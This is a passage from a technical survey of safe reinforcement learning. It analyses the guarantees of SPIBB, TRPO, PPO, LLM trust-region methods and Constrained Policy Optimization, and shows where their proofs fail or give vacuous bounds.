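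Collecting more data does not help, because a million visits split evenly give the same ratio. An uneven split raises the ratio to 2.1 when one end state has 90 visits and the other has 10. With n end states, the ratio is at least √n, so for any discount factor γ, enough end states will violate the assumption. Two are enough when γ is above 0.707, and five when γ is 0.5.

The example works just as well if both end states lead back to the start. The start state still has twice as many visits as either of the others, and the ratio is still 1.41. This answers the possible objection that uncertainty at an end state is harmless because nothing happens after it.

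The assumption also fails outside contrived examples. Scholl and colleagues tested it on the random problems from Nadjahi and colleagues' experiments, which typically use a discount factor of 0.95. For discount factors above 0.6, they found no combination of baseline and dataset that satisfied the assumption at every state-action pair.

The counterexample refutes the proof, but it does not show that Soft-SPIBB produces bad policies. It could not show this, because its agent has only one action and so can never do worse than the baseline. In the version that loops back to the start, the uncertainty alternately rises and falls by a factor of 1.41. Its discounted total is about 24 times the initial uncertainty, compared with 20 if it had stayed constant. A proof that relied on a weaker condition might therefore still be possible, but Scholl and colleagues took a different approach.

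By then, other work had repeated the claim. Simão and colleagues announced formal safety bounds for both SPIBB and Soft-SPIBB with an estimated baseline, but their theorem only extends an existing guarantee, and Soft-SPIBB has none to extend. Leurent (2020), in a doctoral thesis on autonomous driving, cited Soft-SPIBB as an example of guarantees that hold "under some conditions, e.g. for finite MDPs". Both works mentioned conditions, but neither explained that the guarantee depended on a condition on how uncertainty spreads, or that this condition was hard to satisfy.

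### A theorem that holds, and what it certifies

Nadjahi and colleagues gave another theorem that does not use κ. It covers only policies that look at least as good as the baseline in every state, judged by the baseline's estimated action values. Only the versions of their algorithms that stop after one round of improvement meet this requirement. In the experiments, stopping early did not make the policies safer, and it made them perform worse on larger datasets.

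The proof of this theorem also had a gap. It uses Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the error of an average of independent quantities, but the action values come from solving the estimated model and are not such an average. Scholl and colleagues replaced them with Monte Carlo estimates: for each state-action pair, the average of the returns that followed each recorded visit. Their algorithm, Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, keeps the budget and adds the requirement that in every state

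Σ_a Q̂(s,a) π(a|s) ≥ Σ_a Q̂(s,a) π_b(a|s),

where Q̂ is the Monte Carlo estimate. With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy then falls short of the baseline by at most

ε G_max / (1−γ),

where G_max is the largest possible absolute return.

The proof is a direct use of the performance difference lemma. In each state, the new policy's true expected advantage consists of an estimated part and an error. The added requirement makes the estimated part nonnegative, and the budget limits the error to ε G_max. Because both hold in every state, the lemma gives the bound whichever states the new policy visits. The uncertainty measure is also smaller than before, since the proof has to estimate only one number per pair:

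e(s,a) = √[ (2 / N(s,a)) × log( 2 |S| |A| / δ ) ].

The theorem requires a finite table and independence among the returns averaged for each state-action pair. The second condition is hard to meet with data from one long run, because returns from repeated visits to the same pair can overlap. At γ = 0.95, if the agent visits a pair twice, ten steps apart, the earlier return includes the later one with a weight of about 0.6.

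Scholl and colleagues tested the bound on Wet Chicken, the river task. They set ε = 0.01, which allows a shortfall of 8 below the baseline's 29.5 when G_max = 40. The table gives the 1%-CVaR over 10,000 runs next to the score each method certified. The variance-based version replaces Hoeffding's inequality with a bound by Maurer and Pontil, which is tighter when the recorded returns vary little. DUIPI is another method, with a different kind of bound.

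| Steps of data | Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB | Variance-based version | Certified for both | DUIPI | Certified for DUIPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 21.5 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| 10,000 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 21.5 | 29.7 | 26.5 |
| 50,000 | 30.1 | 30.3 | 21.5 | 29.7 | 28.2 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 21.5 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| 500,000 | 31.4 | 33.7 | 21.5 | 37.7 | 37.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 21.5 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

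The repaired method never violated its guarantee, but the guarantee is weak. After a million steps, the method's 1%-CVaR is 32.1, while the certified score is still 21.5, hardly better than acting at random. The best possible policy scores 43.1. The certified score doesn't improve with more data because it depends only on ε, the budget the user fixes in advance. More data only allows larger changes to the policy within that budget.

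Those changes remain small. If a million steps were spread evenly over the 125 pairs, each would have 8,000 visits and, with δ = 0.01, an uncertainty of about 0.05. A budget of 0.01 would then let the policy move only about 10% of the probability from one action to another. Switching completely between two actions would take about 810,000 visits to each. Halving ε raises the certified score to 25.5 but lowers the 1%-CVaR after a million steps to 30.9. No choice of ε can certify an improvement, because the bound is below the baseline's score for any positive ε, and the policy cannot change when ε is zero.

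DUIPI ("diagonal approximation of uncertainty incorporating policy iteration"), which Schneegass and colleagues proposed in 2010, can certify an improvement. It estimates the value of each action and the variance of that estimate. Each Bellman update carries forward the variances of the next values and adds variance for the uncertain transition probabilities and rewards. The algorithm then subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from each value, which favors actions with reliable estimates. If the errors are normally distributed, subtracting 2.33 standard deviations gives a lower bound on the value that holds with 99% confidence.

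After a million steps, this limit is 37.6 and the 1%-CVaR is 38.0, a far tighter fit. However, nobody has proved that the errors are normally distributed. The variance is also approximate, because the calculation treats the Bellman update as linear in the estimated quantities and ignores correlations between errors at different pairs, although these errors come from the same data. When Scholl and colleagues tuned the methods for performance instead, DUIPI did poorly on the same task, apparently because it estimated the variance badly. It could also choose actions absent from the data until they added a rule against this. The close fit in the table is encouraging for Wet Chicken, but no theorem extends it to other tasks.

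In the comparison tuned for performance, the methods with proofs did worst within the SPIBB family. The best was a variant of Soft-SPIBB that counts only increases in the probability of uncertain actions against its budget, and it has no safety proof. The original Soft-SPIBB came second, slightly ahead of the repaired version, and SPIBB came last. Wienhöft and colleagues and Galesloot and colleagues nevertheless built their later guarantees on SPIBB, whose proof does not need the assumption about κ.

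### The neural version

For continuous states, Nadjahi and colleagues combined the budget with a deep Q-network, as Laroche and colleagues had done with the cut-off. The training target becomes

y = r + γ Σ π(a′|s′) Q(s′,a′),

where π is the best policy that the budget allows under the current estimates. They prove that with exact visit counts this gives the same result as the tabular algorithm. In a continuous space they again use distance-based pseudo-counts Ñ(s,a), and they replace the error bound, which would be infinite, with 1/√Ñ(s,a). This removes δ from the formula, so ε no longer corresponds to any level of confidence.

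The paper acknowledges "the lack of theoretical safety guarantees with function approximation", but the safety proof had already failed for tables with 50 states. Checking only what a neural implementation changes would have missed this error. The repaired theorem does not extend to the network either, because its Monte Carlo averages need repeated visits to the same state.

The neural version still performed well on the helicopter task. With 10,000 transitions and the best setting for each method, it averaged 3.61, compared with 3.39 for SPIBB-DQN and 2.30 for the baseline. Its worst 10% of runs averaged 2.69, better than the baseline's overall average. With 1,000 transitions, it did no better than SPIBB-DQN.

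These figures come from 300 training runs but only 20 datasets, with 15 runs on each. If one dataset in a hundred led to a bad policy, a test with 20 datasets would include none of the bad ones 82% of the time. Simão and colleagues' 1,000 datasets of each size are much stronger evidence. When Soft-SPIBB knew the true baseline, it beat the baseline's average score on 99% of the datasets with 3,000 transitions and on practically all of those with 10,000.

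## Small policy updates, from conservative policy iteration to language models

An approach older than SPIBB needs no visit counts. The agent collects fresh data with its current policy and changes that policy only slightly at each update. The theorems behind this approach hold for neural networks as well as tables, but the steps they allow are so small that practical algorithms ignore the limits.

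### Mixing in a little of the new policy

Using the old policy's visits in the performance difference lemma, in place of the new policy's, gives the surrogate gain,

L(π′) = E[ A^π(s,a) ] / (1−γ),

where the states s come from the occupancy of the old policy π and the actions a from the new policy π′. For very small changes the surrogate gain matches the true gain. For large ones it can have the wrong sign, as with the policy that appeared to gain 0.79 per step and really lost 1.1.

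Kakade and Langford worked out how large a change is safe. Their algorithm, conservative policy iteration, looks for a policy π′ that mostly chooses actions with high advantages, but it does not switch to π′ outright. In every state, the agent follows π′ with probability α and the old policy otherwise. The return then rises by at least

(α / (1−γ)) × ( A − 2αγε / (1 − γ(1−α)) ),

where A is the average advantage of π′ over the states that the old policy visits, and ε is the largest absolute value of its expected advantage in any single state.

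The proof uses the fact that the agent behaves exactly like the old policy until it first takes an action from π′. Its state at that point therefore has the same distribution as under the old policy, so the surrogate gain measures the action's value correctly. Errors come only from later actions from π′, and for small α the chance of taking at least two actions from π′ is roughly proportional to α². The surrogate gain is proportional to α, so if A is positive, a small enough α always gives a net improvement.

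α may have to be very small to guarantee improvement. In the example, A is 0.79 and ε is 20. At γ = 0.95, the bound is positive only when α is below about 0.1%. The best α, about 0.05%, guarantees an increase in return of 0.004, whereas the surrogate gain from switching completely is 15.8.

Kakade and Langford also allow for sampling error. The agent estimates A from sampled runs to within a third of a tolerance τ, and stops when the estimate falls below 2τ/3. With probability at least 1 − δ, every update improves the policy, and the algorithm stops after at most 72R²/τ² updates, where R is the largest reward. With R = 1 and τ = 0.01, the limit is 720,000 updates, each guaranteed to add at least 0.0000014 to the average reward per step. The number of states does not appear in any of these formulas. The advantages also don't have to be accurate in every state, because a small average error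 is enough to find a suitable π′.

However, the guarantee applies to the return from a "restart distribution", a spread of states from which the agent must be able to begin. Kakade and Langford want this spread to be fairly even, so that the agent sees states it would otherwise rarely reach. This matters for safety because, as they acknowledge, an update cannot in general improve both this return and the return from the real starting states. The mixtures are also awkward to use with neural networks, since after a thousand updates the policy is a blend of a thousand and one networks.

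Metelli and colleagues later tightened the bound and derived three algorithms from it, including one that chooses a separate α for each state. They considered only finite problems and tested the algorithms on chains of states, a prison-escape problem and a simplified Blackjack.

### A bound for any policy

Schulman and colleagues removed the need for mixtures. They measure the change in the policy by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

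KL(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) log( π(a|s) / π′(a|s) ).

It is zero if the two policies agree in state s. Changing a 50:50 choice between two actions to 57:43 gives a KL divergence of about 0.01. For any two policies,

J(π′) − J(π) ≥ L(π′) − [ 4εγ / (1−γ)² ] × max KL(s),

where the maximum is over all states, and ε is now the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state.

If the new policy equals the old one, the right-hand side is zero. The policy that maximises the right-hand side therefore gives a value of at least zero, so its return is no lower than the old policy's. This argument works for any set of policies that includes the current one, such as all the policies a given network can represent. For continuous states, Schulman and colleagues replace the sums with integrals. But the theorem requires exact advantages and a maximum over every state, including those the agent has never seen.

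The penalty can be larger than any possible return. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the coefficient is 39,600, so a KL divergence of 0.01 gives a penalty of 396. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can have a return above 100.

The theorem can guarantee improvement only for very small steps. The surrogate gain is at most ε/(1−γ) times the summed change in the action probabilities, and Pinsker's inequality limits that change to √(2 KL). At γ = 0.99, the penalty therefore exceeds any possible gain once the maximum KL divergence is above 0.000013, whatever the value of ε. A divergence of that size corresponds to changing a 50:50 choice to about 50.25:49.75. With ε = 1, the theorem can certify a gain of at most 0.13 from a single update, on a scale of 0 to 100.

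### From the theorem to the code

Schulman and colleagues write that the theoretical coefficient leads to "prohibitively small steps". Their practical algorithm, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), replaces most parts of the theorem with something easier to compute. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), introduced two years later, departs further from the theorem.

| In the theorem | In TRPO | In PPO |
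|---|---|---|
| Maximum KL over all states | Average KL over sampled states | No limit on KL; clipping for each sampled action |
| Penalty 4εγ/(1−γ)² | Limit of 0.01, chosen by hand | Clipping width, often 0.2, chosen by hand |
| Exact advantages | Estimates from sampled runs | Estimates from sampled runs |
| Exact maximisation | One approximate step and a line search | Repeated gradient steps |

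TRPO's KL divergence limit of 0.01 is nearly 800 times the largest value at which the theorem could guarantee any improvement for γ = 0.99. A penalty also shrinks the best step when there is little left to gain, whereas a fixed limit permits a step of the same size even if the estimated advantages are mostly noise.

Limiting the average KL divergence instead of the maximum weakens the protection in rare states. A policy that stays the same in 99% of visits and has a KL divergence of 1 in the other 1% just meets an average limit of 0.01. Schulman and colleagues could test the maximum version only on cart-pole, the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, where the policy had six parameters. The maximum version learned somewhat more slowly than the average version. They took this as a sign that the two limits have similar effects, but one small task is weak evidence, particularly about rare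 states.

Achiam (2016), in *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration*, proved a bound that uses the average. It subtracts from the average advantage a penalty of

(γε / (1−γ)) × (average summed change in the action probabilities),

and Achiam proposes an algorithm that maximises the difference, with "guaranteed non-decreasing returns". The guarantee is correct, but for an unhelpful reason. The average advantage can never exceed ε times the same average change. If γ is above one half, the penalty is therefore larger than any possible gain, and the best policy by this measure is always the current one. At γ = 0.99, the penalty is at least 99 times the gain.

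A sharper version of the bound replaces ε with the new policy's largest expected advantage in any state, which shrinks as the policies get closer. It can certify small steps but brings back a maximum over all states. For TRPO, it limits the loss from one update to √(2δ) × γ/(1−γ)² times that largest advantage, where δ is the KL limit. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 1,400, so if returns lie between 0 and 100, the bound is uninformative unless the new policy's expected advantage is below 0.07 in every state. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) relies on the same kind of bound.

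Schulman and colleagues note that their theory ignores the error in estimating advantages from samples, and that Kakade and Langford's treatment of this error would carry over. Achiam adds the missing term, which increases the penalty in each state in proportion to the largest error in the estimated advantages there. Computing that error requires the true advantages, so in practice the user has to guess it.

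TRPO nevertheless worked well. It learned to control simulated swimming, hopping and walking robots, whereas a version with a fixed penalty never learned to hop or walk forwards. With one set of parameters, it also reached reasonable scores on seven Atari games, though it beat earlier methods on only some of them. According to the abstract, TRPO "tends to give monotonic improvement". But the learning curves for the robots are averages over five runs, which can hide a drop in any one of them, and each Atari result comes from a single run. The results show that the algorithm learns reliably, but they don't show how often an update makes the policy worse.

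### Clipping in place of a limit

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) starts from the observation that the theory calls for a penalty, but that a fixed penalty coefficient did not work well enough in experiments. PPO's best-known version uses the ratio r between the new and old probabilities of each sampled action, and maximises the average of

min( r × Â, clip(r, 1−c, 1+c) × Â ),

where Â is the estimated advantage and the clip function moves r to the nearest value between 1−c and 1+c. Suppose c is 0.2 and an action turned out better than average. Raising its probability increases the objective until r reaches 1.2, after which a further increase brings no reward.

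Clipping removes the incentive for large changes without preventing them. Once r is above 1.2 for a good action, the objective is flat, so it doesn't pull r back. Because states share the policy's parameters, gradients from other samples can push r further. *Mirror Learning* (2022) states that PPO fails to constrain the size of its updates, whether measured by KL divergence or by the ratios. Even if clipping kept every ratio within its limits, it would still allow updates far too large for TRPO's theorem. For example, changing a 50:50 choice to 60:40 gives ratios of 1.2 and 0.8, which are just allowed, but the KL divergence is 0.02, about 1,600 times the largest value the theorem could certify at γ = 0.99.

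In 2020, *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, by Ilyas and colleagues, found that in implementations of the time, the gradient estimates correlated poorly with the true gradient, the value networks did not fit the true values, and the surrogate objective often failed to match the true reward. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, published the same year by Engstrom and colleagues, found that code details such as reward scaling and learning-rate schedules accounted for most of PPO's advantage over TRPO. These findings made it hard to credit PPO's success to its approximation of a trust region, the set of policies close enough to the old one for the theorem to apply.

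*Mirror Learning* offers a different explanation. It proves that a large class of updates never lowers the return, and the class includes PPO's even though PPO has no trust region. For PPO, the argument is short:

1. In any state, the old policy scores exactly zero on the clipped objective, because all its ratios are 1 and its advantages average to zero.
2. The policy that maximises the objective in that state therefore scores at least zero.
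3. The clipped objective is never larger than the unclipped one, so the new policy's expected advantage in that state is also at least zero.
4. If this holds in every state, the performance difference lemma implies that the return cannot fall, whichever states the new policy visits.

The proof does not limit the step size, but it assumes exact advantages, exact maximisation, and a policy that can be chosen separately in each state, as in a table. A network meets none of these conditions. Its parameters affect many states at once, so training can raise the average objective by making large gains in common states while doing worse in rare ones. Whether the new policy is an improvement then depends on how often it visits each state, and the proof no longer applies. The proof is good evidence that clipping is a sensible rule in principle, but it adds no guarantee for a network trained with PPO.

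### Responses of thousands of tokens

Developers now also use PPO and its variants to train large language models. The state is the prompt plus the tokens (words or pieces of words) written so far, and the action is the next token. The reward usually comes only at the end, for example 1 for a correct answer to a math problem and 0 for a wrong one. Developers normally don't discount it, because a correct answer is worth as much after 4,000 tokens as after 400.

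Without discounting, γ is 1 and TRPO's penalty is infinite. Li, Tsu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fibration Policy Optimization* that TRPO's trust region then contains only the old policy, so it permits no update. They calculate its radius as (1−γ)/(8γ), which is about 0.0013 at γ = 0.99 and zero at γ = 1. For language models, they keep the trust region but treat its radius as a setting to be tuned, and they show how PPO and two popular variants, GRPO and GSPO, follow from an exact trust-region method by successive relaxations. This explains where the clipping rules come from, but a tuned radius does not guarantee improvement.

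The infinite penalty comes from analysing a task that never ends, whereas a response has a maximum length. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derive a bound for responses of up to T tokens:

J(π′) − J(π) ≥ L − 2ξ T(T−1) D².

Here J is the average reward, L is the surrogate gain for a whole response, and ξ is the largest absolute reward. D is the largest total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences) between the old and new next-token probabilities in any context. The trust region is no longer empty, but it is tiny. The surrogate gain is at most 2ξTD, so the bound can be positive only if D is below 1/(T−1). For T = 4,096 tokens, the update can shift at most 0.024% of the next-token probability in any context.

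Qi and colleagues also give a bound based on an average. It subtracts from the surrogate gain a penalty of 4ξ times the expected total variation distance, summed over the tokens of a response. This bound is tighter for long responses, as they say, but it can never certify an improvement, because the surrogate gain is at most 2ξ times the same sum, or half the penalty. The safest choice by this bound is therefore to leave the model unchanged, as with Achiam's algorithm.

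### What masking certifies

In practice, the two policies can differ even when their parameters are identical. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu et al., 2025) points out that developers generate responses with one software system and compute gradients with another, and that the two systems round numbers differently. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks, a rounding difference can change which subnetworks are used. A token may then have a probability of 0.9 in one system and 0.001 in the other. The policies also differ because training often uses responses from a slightly older version of the model.

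Li and colleagues compare the classical bound on the difference between the surrogate gain and the true gain with several new bounds. They calculate the bounds for 4,096 tokens, with a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 in every context and a reward between 0 and 1.

| Bound | Growth with length T | Error limit from KL alone | With total variation as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | T² | 1,677 | 839 |
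| Coupling, with probabilities capped at 1 | T | 113.8 | 79.9 |
| Pinsker-Marginal | T^1.5 | 35.0 | 24.7 |
| Mixed | T | 8.2 | 4.1 |

The classical bound assumes that the difference between the contexts the two policies reach grows in proportion to the number of tokens. The Pinsker-Marginal bound uses the fact that KL divergences add up token by token, while the total variation distance grows only with the square root of their sum. The Mixed bound compares the two policies' distributions of complete responses, which in this example have a KL divergence of 0.01 and a total variation distance of 0.05.

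The improvement is large, but the paper calls 1,677 vacuous because the reward is at most 1, and 8.2 and 4.1 are vacuous for the same reason. A total variation distance of 0.05 between complete responses limits the change in average reward to 0.05, about an eightieth of the 4.1 error limit. The Pinsker-Marginal bound falls below 1 only when the KL divergence in every context is under about 0.0000029.

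All these bounds depend on the largest divergence in any context, and a small average does not limit it. If one context occurs with probability p and has a KL divergence of 1, and all others have a divergence of 0, the average is p, which can be arbitrarily close to zero while the maximum stays at 1. Li and colleagues therefore propose masking every response that contains a token whose KL divergence exceeds a threshold, which leaves that response out of the gradient. They can compute the divergence exactly in the contexts that occur because the software stores the full next-token probabilities.

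The paper's abstract claims the "first non-vacuous monotonic improvement guarantees" for training on long responses, but the theorem's error bound requires the KL limit to hold in every context the model could reach, not just in the responses that pass the test. If the limit holds everywhere, no response fails and masking removes nothing. Otherwise the bound is invalid, and Li and colleagues show that the masked surrogate gain can be far from the full one even when very few responses fail.

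They explain this clearly and describe masking as a way to test the condition and make the gradients less erratic. They suggest checking that more than 70% of responses pass. This threshold is much too lenient as a test of the condition, since even one failed response means the limit does not hold in that context. Even if every response in a batch passes, the limit may still be violated in contexts the batch did not include.

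An appendix gives a bound that avoids the condition:

J(π′) − J(π) ≥ L_masked − B − r − D_seq,

where L_masked is the surrogate gain on the accepted responses, B limits its error, r is the share of responses rejected, and D_seq is the total variation distance between complete responses. This bound cannot certify an improvement either. The true gain on the accepted responses is at most D_seq, and the surrogate overstates it by at most B, so L_masked is at most D_seq + B. Substituting this leaves at most −r on the right-hand side. The bound can limit a loss, but it can never establish a gain.

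The experiments support masking as a practical technique. Li and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on mathematics problems and tested it on AIME25, a set of competition problems. With masking, training stayed stable and scores rose, whereas PPO's clipping increased the mismatch between the two systems. The threshold was a KL divergence of 0.05, 500 times the value in the worked example. At this threshold, the Pinsker-Marginal bound for a 4,096-token response is about 2,600. Limits of 0.1 on the maximum and 0.002 on the average each failed alone but worked together, a result with no counterpart in the theorem.

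Masking also excludes long responses more often than short ones. If each token independently has a 0.01% chance of exceeding the threshold, about 4% of 400-token responses fail, compared with 34% of 4,096-token responses. To correct this, Li and colleagues propose variants that use averages, but these control the maximum less tightly.

### Better measures of change

Other work from 2026 keeps PPO's general method but changes how it measures the size of an update. Qi and colleagues show that PPO's probability ratio is a poor measure when the vocabulary has many thousands of tokens. Raising a rare token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 gives a ratio of 100, which PPO clips, although only about 1% of the probability has moved. Lowering a common token's probability from 0.99 to 0.80 gives a ratio of 0.81, which is within the usual clipping limits, although 19% of the probability has moved.

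The average of |r − 1| over all tokens is twice the total variation distance, so PPO in effect estimates this distance from a single sample. In the second case, the sample is the common token 99 times out of 100, and that token does not trigger clipping. The 19% shift is nearly 800 times the largest change that Qi and colleagues' bound could certify for 4,096 tokens.

DPPO estimates the distance more directly. One version uses the change in the sampled token's probability instead of the ratio of its new probability to its old one. In tests on AIME24 problems with a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, DPPO was more stable than GRPO and scored significantly higher. Its estimate is closer to the quantity in the theorem, but only for contexts that occur in training.

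*Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to a family of divergence measures. Its best version improved on standard GRPO by up to 50% on mathematics and 14% on coding. The paper also gives a "monotonic performance improvement guarantee", which is TRPO's theorem with another measure in place of the KL divergence. The guarantee still contains the maximum over all states and the factor 1/(1−γ)², which is infinite without discounting. The algorithm replaces the maximum with an estimate from each sampled token and the constraint with a clipping rule. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) similarly gives its guarantee with the maximum KL divergence over all prompts, then limits the average over a batch "for tractability", as TRPO did in 2015.

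## Cost limits and estimated state visits

The goal in a constrained MDP is to find the policy π with the highest return J(π) that keeps the expected discounted cost J_C(π) within a limit D. This problem has an exact solution when it is finite and its transition probabilities are known. Deep methods have to estimate either how a small policy update changes the cost or how often a new policy would visit each state.

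### The exact solution for a finite problem

The return depends on the policy in a complicated way, because changing an action in one state changes how often the agent visits the others. It depends on the occupancy in a simple way: multiply the share of time spent on each state-action pair by that pair's reward, and add up. The exact method therefore chooses the occupancy d(s,a) directly. Lee, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *COptiDICE*, build on the standard linear program from Altman's book:

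maximise Σ d(s,a) r(s,a)

subject to

Σ d(s,a) c(s,a) ≤ (1−γ) D,

Σ_a′ d(s′,a′) = (1−γ) p₀(s′) + γ Σ d(s,a) P(s′|s,a) for every state s′,

d(s,a) ≥ 0 for every pair.

Here c is the cost and p₀(s′) is the probability of starting in s′. The flow constraints in the third line require the time spent in each state to equal the time accounted for by starting there and arriving from elsewhere. Any d that satisfies them is the occupancy of a policy that takes action a in state s with probability d(s,a) / Σ_a′ d(s,a′). For the five-by-five grid, the program has 100 unknowns, 25 flow equations and one cost limit, and a standard solver finds the optimum.

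The best policy may have to randomise. For example, suppose a task has one state and two actions. The risky action earns 1 and costs 1 at every step, and the safe action earns and costs nothing. With γ = 0.95, always taking the risky action gives a total discounted cost of 20. If the limit is 5, the program gives the risky action a share of 0.25, so the best policy takes it with probability 0.25 at each step.

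The linear program's solution is exact only for the model used to compute it. Lee and colleagues generated 10,000 random finite problems with a limit of 0.1 on the average cost per step, and collected data with a policy whose cost was 0.09. When they solved the linear program for a model estimated from small datasets, the resulting policy far exceeded the limit in the true environment. The solver had exploited the model's errors in rarely sampled state-action pairs. Laroche and colleagues saw the same problem when they planned on an estimated model of a grid environment.

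### Putting a price on cost

Lagrangian methods replace the limit with a price, λ, and solve

min over λ ≥ 0, max over π: J(π) − λ (J_C(π) − D).

For a fixed λ, the problem is ordinary reinforcement learning with reward r − λc, so any standard algorithm applies. The program raises λ while the cost is above the limit and lowers it while the cost is below.

In the one-state task, the risky action is worth 1 − λ per step, so the best policy always takes it when λ is below 1, at a cost of 20, and never takes it when λ is above 1, at a cost of 0. An algorithm that finds the best policy for each value of λ therefore alternates between these two policies. Its average cost over training can settle at the limit of 5, even though a quarter of the policies the agent ran had a cost four times the limit.

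Neural network policies change more gradually, but the Lagrange multiplier still lags behind their behaviour. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) points out that a Lagrangian policy is safe only asymptotically and that the method guarantees little about the policies used during training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same warning and recommends additional safeguards for physical systems.

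### Constrained Policy Optimization

*Constrained Policy Optimization*, which Achiam wrote with three colleagues, set out to keep every policy within the limit during training. The algorithm, CPO, adds a cost limit to TRPO's small updates. Its theory starts from a bound on the new policy's cost:

J_C(π′) ≤ J_C(π) + L_C(π′) + [ √2 γ ε_C / (1−γ)² ] × √KL.

L_C is the surrogate change in cost, estimated over the old policy's state visits. KL is the average KL divergence over those visits, and ε_C is the largest absolute value of the new policy's expected cost advantage across all states. The proof is written for finite state spaces, but the number of states does not appear in the bound.

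An update that keeps the whole right-hand side below D is certain to respect the limit, but it is also tiny. For example, if γ = 0.99, ε_C = 1, the current policy's cost is 5 below the limit, and the surrogate cost does not change, the KL divergence can be at most 0.00000013. This corresponds to changing a 50:50 choice to about 50.025:49.975.

CPO drops the last term and instead limits the KL divergence to δ, as TRPO does. What remains is a guarantee that the new policy's cost exceeds D by at most

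√(2δ) γ ε_C / (1−γ)².

This is TRPO's worst-case loss with cost in place of return, so δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε_C = 1 again give 1,400. If each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost cannot exceed 100. With a limit of 25, the bound on total cost is below 100 only if ε_C is below about 0.054, and nobody can check this from samples because ε_C is a maximum over all states.

The excess does not accumulate, because every update measures the current cost afresh. But the guarantee assumes that CPO solves its update problem exactly, and that a solution exists. For a network with thousands of parameters, the program solves a linear approximation:

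maximise g·Δ subject to (J_C(π) − D) + b·Δ ≤ 0 and ½ ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ.

Δ is the change in the parameters, g and b are the gradients of return and cost, and the matrix H approximates the KL divergence. Suppose H is the identity matrix and b has length 10. With δ = 0.01, the step can be at most 0.14 long, which changes the predicted cost by at most 1.4. A policy that is 1 over the limit can return to it in one update, but no permitted step satisfies the constraint for a policy that is 3 over.

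CPO then takes a recovery step, which moves the policy as far as allowed in the direction that lowers the cost fastest, without regard to the reward. The bound does not cover recovery steps. In the example, the policy would still be over the limit after each of the next two updates, and the agent would be running it to collect data.

Before accepting any step, CPO shortens it until sampled estimates satisfy the constraints. These samples come from the old policy, so the check cannot detect costs that arise because the new policy visits different states. To leave a margin, the paper adds to the cost a learned model's predicted probability of soon entering an unsafe state.

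In the paper's experiments, simulated point masses, four-legged robots and humanoids had to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone, or collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO's average cost stayed close to the limit, and matched it almost exactly in the simplest tasks. A Lagrangian method with equivalent trust-region updates often exceeded the limit. In one task it kept to the limit until around iteration 350, when the four-legged robot learned to run and the cost rose faster than the Lagrange multiplier. These results are averages over five or ten runs, and in most tasks the reported cost includes the safety margin, because CPO constrains the cost with that margin included.

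The results support CPO as a practical method, but not the statement in the paper's review of earlier work that CPO "guarantees constraint satisfaction throughout training". The abstract's weaker claim of "near-constraint satisfaction" is also too strong, given an excess of 1,400.

### What the benchmarks found

In 2019, Achiam, Alex Ray and Dario Amodei at OpenAI tested the claim on harder tasks. They built Safety Gym, in which simulated robots reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards. Their report, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that approximation errors kept CPO from fully meeting the cost limit in nearly all environments. Lagrangian versions of TRPO and PPO enforced the limit more reliably, though they have no guarantee for individual updates.

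Researchers now mostly use an extended version called Safety Gymnasium, where CPO has done no better at meeting cost limits. *SteinGate* (2026) compared it with newer methods on four tasks. CPO earned relatively high returns, but its costs stayed close to or above the limit, and it frequently violated the limit during training. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian are still standard baselines. *CSPO* (2026) tests both on nine tasks and aims in part to reduce the oscillation around the limit and speed up recovery from violations.

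Newer methods can do much better on particular tasks. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) reports that fewer than 0.5% of episodes violated the constraint on two of four navigation tasks, with returns close to those of the best competing method. On a third task, with a simulated racing car, keeping violations low reduced the return. The figures are averages over five training runs, which are enough to show that the method usually works but too few to reveal a rare bad run.

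*SB-TRPO* (2025) sets the limit to zero for all the methods it compares. Costs cannot be negative, so an expected cost of zero rules out any cost in practically every run, and low-cost runs can no longer offset high-cost ones. This is difficult for CPO because any policy that still incurs a cost is over the limit, so each update must either remove all of the predicted cost at once or become a recovery step.

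Descriptions of CPO have been slow to reflect these findings. *Fault Identification Enhancement with Reinforcement Learning (FIERL)* (2024), an engineering application, says CPO has theoretical guarantees of near-constraint satisfaction throughout training. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a benchmark, describes improvement "without violating the safety constraints", but adds that this holds under standard approximations.

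### A budget for every state

Chow and colleagues' alternative does keep every policy within the limit, provided the calculations are exact. It gives each state s a budget L(s) for the cost still to come, and allows a policy only if in every state

c(s) + E[ L(s′) ] ≤ L(s).

The immediate cost plus the expected budget of the next state must not exceed the current state's budget. Applying this inequality repeatedly along a run shows that the expected total cost is at most the budget of the starting state, which the method keeps at or below D. Control engineers call a budget function L that satisfies this inequality a Lyapunov function. For a given L, the condition is linear in the action probabilities at each state, so it is easy to enforce.

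The budgets come from a baseline policy that already satisfies the limit. Suppose the baseline has an expected cost of 15, the limit is 25 and a run lasts 100 steps on average. The method can spread the unused 10 evenly, allowing an extra 0.1 per step. Each state's budget is the baseline's expected remaining cost from that state plus 0.1 for each expected remaining step.

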